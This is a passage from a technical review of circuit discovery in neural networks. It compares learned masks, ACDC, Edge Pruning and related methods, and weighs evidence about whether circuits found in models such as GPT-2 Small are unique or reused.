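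Lepori and colleagues reply that the masks in the SCAN experiment targeted a subset of the commands rather than a function such as "repeat the action", so the experiment didn't test for subroutines. Their own masks targeted the two halves of a rule, such as "inside" and "touching" in the odd-one-out task. They tested three visual rules, and two kinds of grammatical agreement in BERT-Small, a four-layer version of BERT.

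The masks could isolate one half of a rule, and inverting them often harmed that half more than the other. However, masks on random networks could also isolate one half, so isolation alone is weak evidence of what the trained network had learned. The inverted masks gave better evidence, distinguishing trained networks from random ones in seven of ten comparisons. They did so in all four comparisons in BERT-Small, but in only three of six in the image network ResNet50. The three failures included both halves of the "inside and touching" rule.

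The comparison also favours the trained networks somewhat. For each trained network, Lepori and colleagues searched 24 combinations of mask settings and chose the one whose inverted mask best separated the two halves. They then applied the same settings to the random networks without searching again.

The masks were more repeatable for some functions than for others. In one ResNet50, three masks for "inside" overlapped by at least 96% in every layer, while three masks for "number", which checks how many shapes a picture contains, overlapped by only 13 to 52%. The overlap between the two functions was lower, at 3 to 32%, which suggests that they are separate. But Lepori and colleagues calculated this using only the weights common to all three masks for each function, and the "number" masks had few weights in common, so a low figure was likely anyway.

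Where this evidence is good, it supports specialisation. The experiments can't show whether a network would reuse the same "inside" detector in two different places, because each half appears only once in a rule. They extend what Csordás and colleagues found for addition and multiplication, but neither support nor challenge the double-addition result.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, come closer to testing reuse. They trained one transformer on ten operations that edit strings of symbols, such as copying, reversing or repeating them. For each operation, they then looked for a circuit, a set of components that accounts for the model's behaviour on it. Their masks apply to neuron outputs instead of weights, and replace each removed output with its average. In small transformers whose correct circuits were already known, the method recovered every neuron in those circuits.

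Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30. Two random circuits that each kept 39% of the neuron outputs, as the largest circuit did, would overlap by about 0.24 on average. The circuits for three operations that rearrange a string (reversing it, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end) overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42.

The copying circuit was the smallest and lay largely inside the others, several of which could also copy strings, as we would expect if the model reuses copying as a step in other operations. Mondorf and colleagues also merged the circuits for repeating and reversing. The merged circuit got 78% on "echo", which copies a string and then repeats its last symbol, although neither circuit could do this alone. Some of the improvement may come simply from restoring more of the model, since the merged circuit is larger than either original.

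This evidence of reuse is compatible with the double-addition result. All ten string operations use the same inputs and outputs, and Csordás and colleagues also found more sharing under that condition. Mondorf and colleagues also measure shared neurons, whereas Csordás and colleagues measure shared weights.

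## From masks on weights to circuits in language models

Mondorf and colleagues found their circuits by masking neuron outputs in a small transformer. Researchers who study larger language models usually work with bigger parts, such as whole attention heads, and also want to know which parts pass information to which.

### A language model as a graph

The attention heads and feedforward blocks of a transformer all read from one running sum and add their outputs to it, so each part receives the outputs of every layer before it. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph in which the nodes are the heads, the blocks, the input and the output, and each edge carries one node's output to a later node. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 feedforward blocks. The usual graph gives each head three separate inputs and has about 32,500 edges.

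When a prompt opens with "When John and Mary went to the store" and ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small continues it with "John". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 attention heads for it by hand. Some of these heads detect that Mary's name appears twice, some steer attention away from it, and some copy the remaining name to the output. A few "negative" heads make the right name less likely.

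To test whether an edge matters, researchers ablate it, which means replacing the value it carries. The replacement can be zero or the value from a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with Alice and Bob going to the store and Charlie giving the milk. If the model still answers "John", the edge probably wasn't carrying anything essential.

### Learned masks as a baseline

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, which automates this test. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, ablating one edge at a time. After each ablation, it measures the KL divergence between the circuit's next-word probabilities and the full model's, which is 0 when they are identical. If the divergence rises by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently.

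Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with subnetwork probing, which they adapted in three ways. Besides dropping the trained classification head, they trained the mask to match the full model's output distribution instead of a set of labels. They also masked the outputs of nodes instead of weights, so that a node with multiplier z passes on

z × (its normal output) + (1 − z) × (its output on the corrupted prompt).

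They then checked how well each method recovered circuits already found by hand. The score is the area under a curve that plots correct parts found against wrong parts included. Perfect recovery scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. Besides IOI, the table covers completing the documentation of a Python function ("docstring") and choosing a plausible end year for a war ("greater-than").

| Trained to match | Task | ACDC, edges | Mask, edges | ACDC, nodes | Mask, nodes |
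|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full output distribution | Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.950 | 0.928 |
| | Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.890 | 0.827 |
| | IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.880 | 0.842 |
| Task score only | Docstring | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.941 |
| | Greater-than | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.766 | 0.811 |
| | IOI | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.777 | 0.797 |

ACDC does better in all six comparisons when both methods match the full distribution, but the mask does better in five of six when both optimise only the task score. The edge columns also put the mask at a disadvantage because it can only remove nodes, while ACDC removes individual edges, and the scoring counts every edge between two surviving nodes as part of the mask's circuit. The node columns are fairer, and the gap narrows there on two of the three tasks in the top half of the table.

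The other caveat is some evidence that the mask is more prone than ACDC to creating a circuit rather than finding one. Conmy and colleagues shuffled the weights of a small two-layer model, then searched it for circuits that matched the original model at completing repeated phrases, as in "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which should end in "ley". As with other reset models, a good method should fail here, but the mask partly succeeded with zero ablation and, to a lesser extent, with corrupted values. All the methods still did much better on the trained model. Zero ablation also made the mask worse at recovering known circuits. When the mask was trained to match the full distribution, its edge scores fell to between 0.16 and 0.49.

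Both methods have trouble with redundancy. In a toy model where either of two heads was enough to produce the output, ACDC removed the first head it tested and kept the other. The mask also kept only one of the two heads, along with some parts that did nothing.

### Masks over edges

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gave each edge its own multiplier. The paper left node masks out of its comparisons because they had performed "much worse than ACDC", a stronger claim than the table above supports. But masking edges removes the mismatch in that comparison.

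Edge Pruning also takes more memory. In an ordinary transformer, later nodes receive only the running sum of earlier outputs, so one node's output can't be removed for one later node and kept for another. Edge Pruning therefore stores every output separately and builds each node's input from its own mixture of normal and corrupted values. Bhaskar and colleagues found it difficult to remove enough edges with edge masks alone, so they added a second set of masks that can remove all of a node's outgoing edges at once.

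"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" reports circuits for a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates that were as faithful as ACDC's with 2.65 times fewer edges. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything else is ablated. The method also scaled to CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times larger than GPT-2 Small. A circuit with 1,041 of that model's 3.9 million edges evaluated logical expressions with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. But the circuit and the full model gave the same answer only 90% of the time, so they made some different mistakes despite their similar accuracy.

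In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) object to corrupted values because they can still carry information about the original prompt. A corrupted IOI sentence, for example, has the same grammar as the real one. When they ran previously published circuits with everything else set to zero, performance dropped to nearly random. Their own method, DiscoGP, masks both weights and edges and trains the resulting circuit to work alone. It also trains the inverted mask to fail, by pushing its output towards equal probabilities for all possible answers. The resulting circuits were almost perfectly accurate, and the model without them did no better than chance.

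This is a stricter standard for a circuit, but it means the inverted mask is no longer an independent test. Csordás and colleagues inverted a mask only after training it, so they could test independently whether the network needed those weights. DiscoGP trains the mask so that the network fails at the task when the mask is inverted. A mask could cause that failure by including a few connections that almost any task needs, even if they have little to do with the target task.

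Learned masks are now among the leading ways to find circuits. On MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, the best methods for finding circuits were mask training and attribution methods, which use gradients to estimate each part's importance. MIB gives higher scores to circuits that preserve performance with as few parts as possible. This scoring makes most sense if smaller circuits are closer to a single mechanism that the model uses.

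### Two circuits for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that there is usually no single mechanism to find. They used DiscoGP's edge masks with zero ablation to find a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 Small. They then trained a second mask with an extra penalty for keeping edges from the first circuit.

The first circuit has 1,158 edges and the second has 1,289. Each ranks the right name above the other name on every prompt. They share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other tasks, the overlap between pairs of accurate circuits was 5 to 11%.

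The two IOI circuits share twice as many edges as expected by chance, though Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500 ≈ 46 edges, an overlap of about 1.9%. Random sets would almost never share twice that many, and the circuits did so despite a penalty for sharing. Without the penalty, two IOI circuits from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%, roughly ten times chance. Very different sets of edges can do the task, but the model's structure still strongly favours some edges over others.

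The overlap in nodes is much higher, at 64.2%, but most of that is expected by chance. The two circuits use 68% and 73% of all nodes, so random sets of nodes of the same sizes would overlap by about 54%.

Chen and colleagues also claim that these circuits are all active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads that take over only after damage. Their removal test makes this doubtful. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model's accuracy falls to 46%, slightly below chance. If the second circuit were an independent route to the answer, the model should have kept most of its accuracy, unless the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits. Either way, the two circuits are less separate than an overlap of 4.1% suggests.

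### Three edges that solve IOI

Chen and colleagues trained 20 circuits with the overlap penalty, and 11 edges still appeared in all of them. The circuits averaged 929 edges, so 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly have no edge in common. A circuit with only the 11 shared edges scored over 90%, and they found three edges that scored 86.7% by themselves.

The three edges form a chain from the input to the first feedforward block, to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. That head is one of the negative heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand. Zero ablation removes the inputs that normally determine where the head attends, so the head probably spreads its attention over the whole prompt. It would then lower the score for "Mary" twice and for "John" only once, leaving "John" with the higher score. If so, the masked model gets the right answer by counting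 names, using a head that normally opposes that answer, which is not how the full model solves the task.

Removing these three edges from the circuits already found cut their average accuracy to 52%. When Chen and colleagues banned the edges while training new masks, they found no circuit that scored above 80% on IOI. They could still find accurate circuits without the edges after separating the prompts by word order, and they conclude that even this core is not indispensable. But separating the prompts makes the task easier. If the right name always comes first, as "John" does in the example, a circuit can score 100% by always outputting the first name. That shortcut fails on the full IOI task, which mixes both orders.

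### What the mask has to reproduce

How much circuits vary between runs depends on what the mask is trained to match. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from different random starting points with two losses, one that rewards only the right answer and one that requires the circuit to match the full model's output distribution.

| Task | Mask has to match | Lowest overlap between two runs | Average edges | Accuracy |
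|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Right answer | 6.4% | 320 | 98.65% |
| | Whole distribution | 34.0% | 499 | 96.95% |
| Docstring | Right answer | 10.9% | 1,749 | 99.75% |
| | Whole distribution | 34.4% | 3,428 | 88.25% |

For IOI, random circuits of these sizes would overlap by less than 1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that matching the whole distribution makes the runs look stable because it keeps edges unrelated to the task. That may explain part of the difference, since these circuits are larger and less accurate.

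But the result also weakens the paper's main claim. Many sets of edges can rank "John" above "Mary", including some that do it differently from the model. Far fewer can also reproduce the probability the model gives to every word. The paper therefore gives strong evidence that more than one circuit can get the right answer, but weaker evidence that the model has many separate mechanisms for producing its actual output. Even with the stricter loss, though, the least similar pair of IOI circuits shared only about a third of their edges, so a single run doesn't identify a definitive circuit.

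Chen and colleagues also prove that circuits with little overlap must exist under certain assumptions. The proof treats each edge as adding a fixed contribution to the output. There are then so many possible sets of edges that two with few edges in common must add up to nearly the same total. If the right answer leads by a wide enough margin, both sets give it. Like the counting argument of Ramanujan and colleagues for random networks, the proof shows that a suitable subset exists but leaves open whether the model uses it. Real transformers also violate the additive assumption, since a head's contribution depends on what the other parts do.

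The circuits ACDC finds also vary if one changes only the order in which it tests the heads within a layer. With corrupted values, its IOI circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 were common to all runs.

A faithful circuit can also combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used an attribution method on Llama-3.1-8B with a dataset that was half arithmetic and half questions about which object is in which box. The resulting circuit reproduced 92% of the full model's preference for the right answer on arithmetic and 70% on the box questions. A circuit found using only one task failed on the other, so the model evidently handles the two differently, but one could not tell this from the mixed circuit's faithfulness.

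The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as IOI with two people and with three. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other in only 43 pairs. Edge overlap predicted these pairs poorly, since the median was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that worked in only one. Edge overlap is therefore weak evidence of whether two circuits work alike.

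### Changing what the mask applies to

One response is to train sparse models, which contain fewer possible circuits for a mask to select. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They then learned masks over individual neurons and channels for 20 simple tasks, replacing each removed unit's activation with its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

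Some circuits are small enough to understand completely. In one model, the circuit for closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the text.

The best evidence that these circuits reflect what the model does comes from a task that requires closing nested lists. The circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The unmasked model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. If the mask had merely created a way to do the task, studying the circuit probably wouldn't have let them predict a new error in the unmasked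 model.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach to reach the most capable models. The masks also left some unnecessary nodes, which the researchers had to remove by hand.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from an existing dense model instead. They approximate each weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices. This creates a layer of intermediate units, each reading from a few inputs and writing to a few outputs. They then rank these units by their estimated effect on the task and keep the top ones, rather than learning a mask over them.

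Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2 Small and then fine-tuned the nonzero values. The resulting model predicted text about as well as a model trained to be sparse from the start (a loss of 3.44 against 3.45), using less than 1% as much training text. Removing its circuits lowered performance on all four tasks tested. Removing the sparse-trained model's circuits had little or no harmful effect on IOI and docstring. However, Yan and colleagues trained that model themselves and left out one of the sparsity constraints that Gao and colleagues used.

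The decomposition doesn't make circuits unique. Yan and colleagues caution that the units can depend on the sample text, the starting point and the level of sparsity. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a circuit found in the fine-tuned model may not exist in the original GPT-2.
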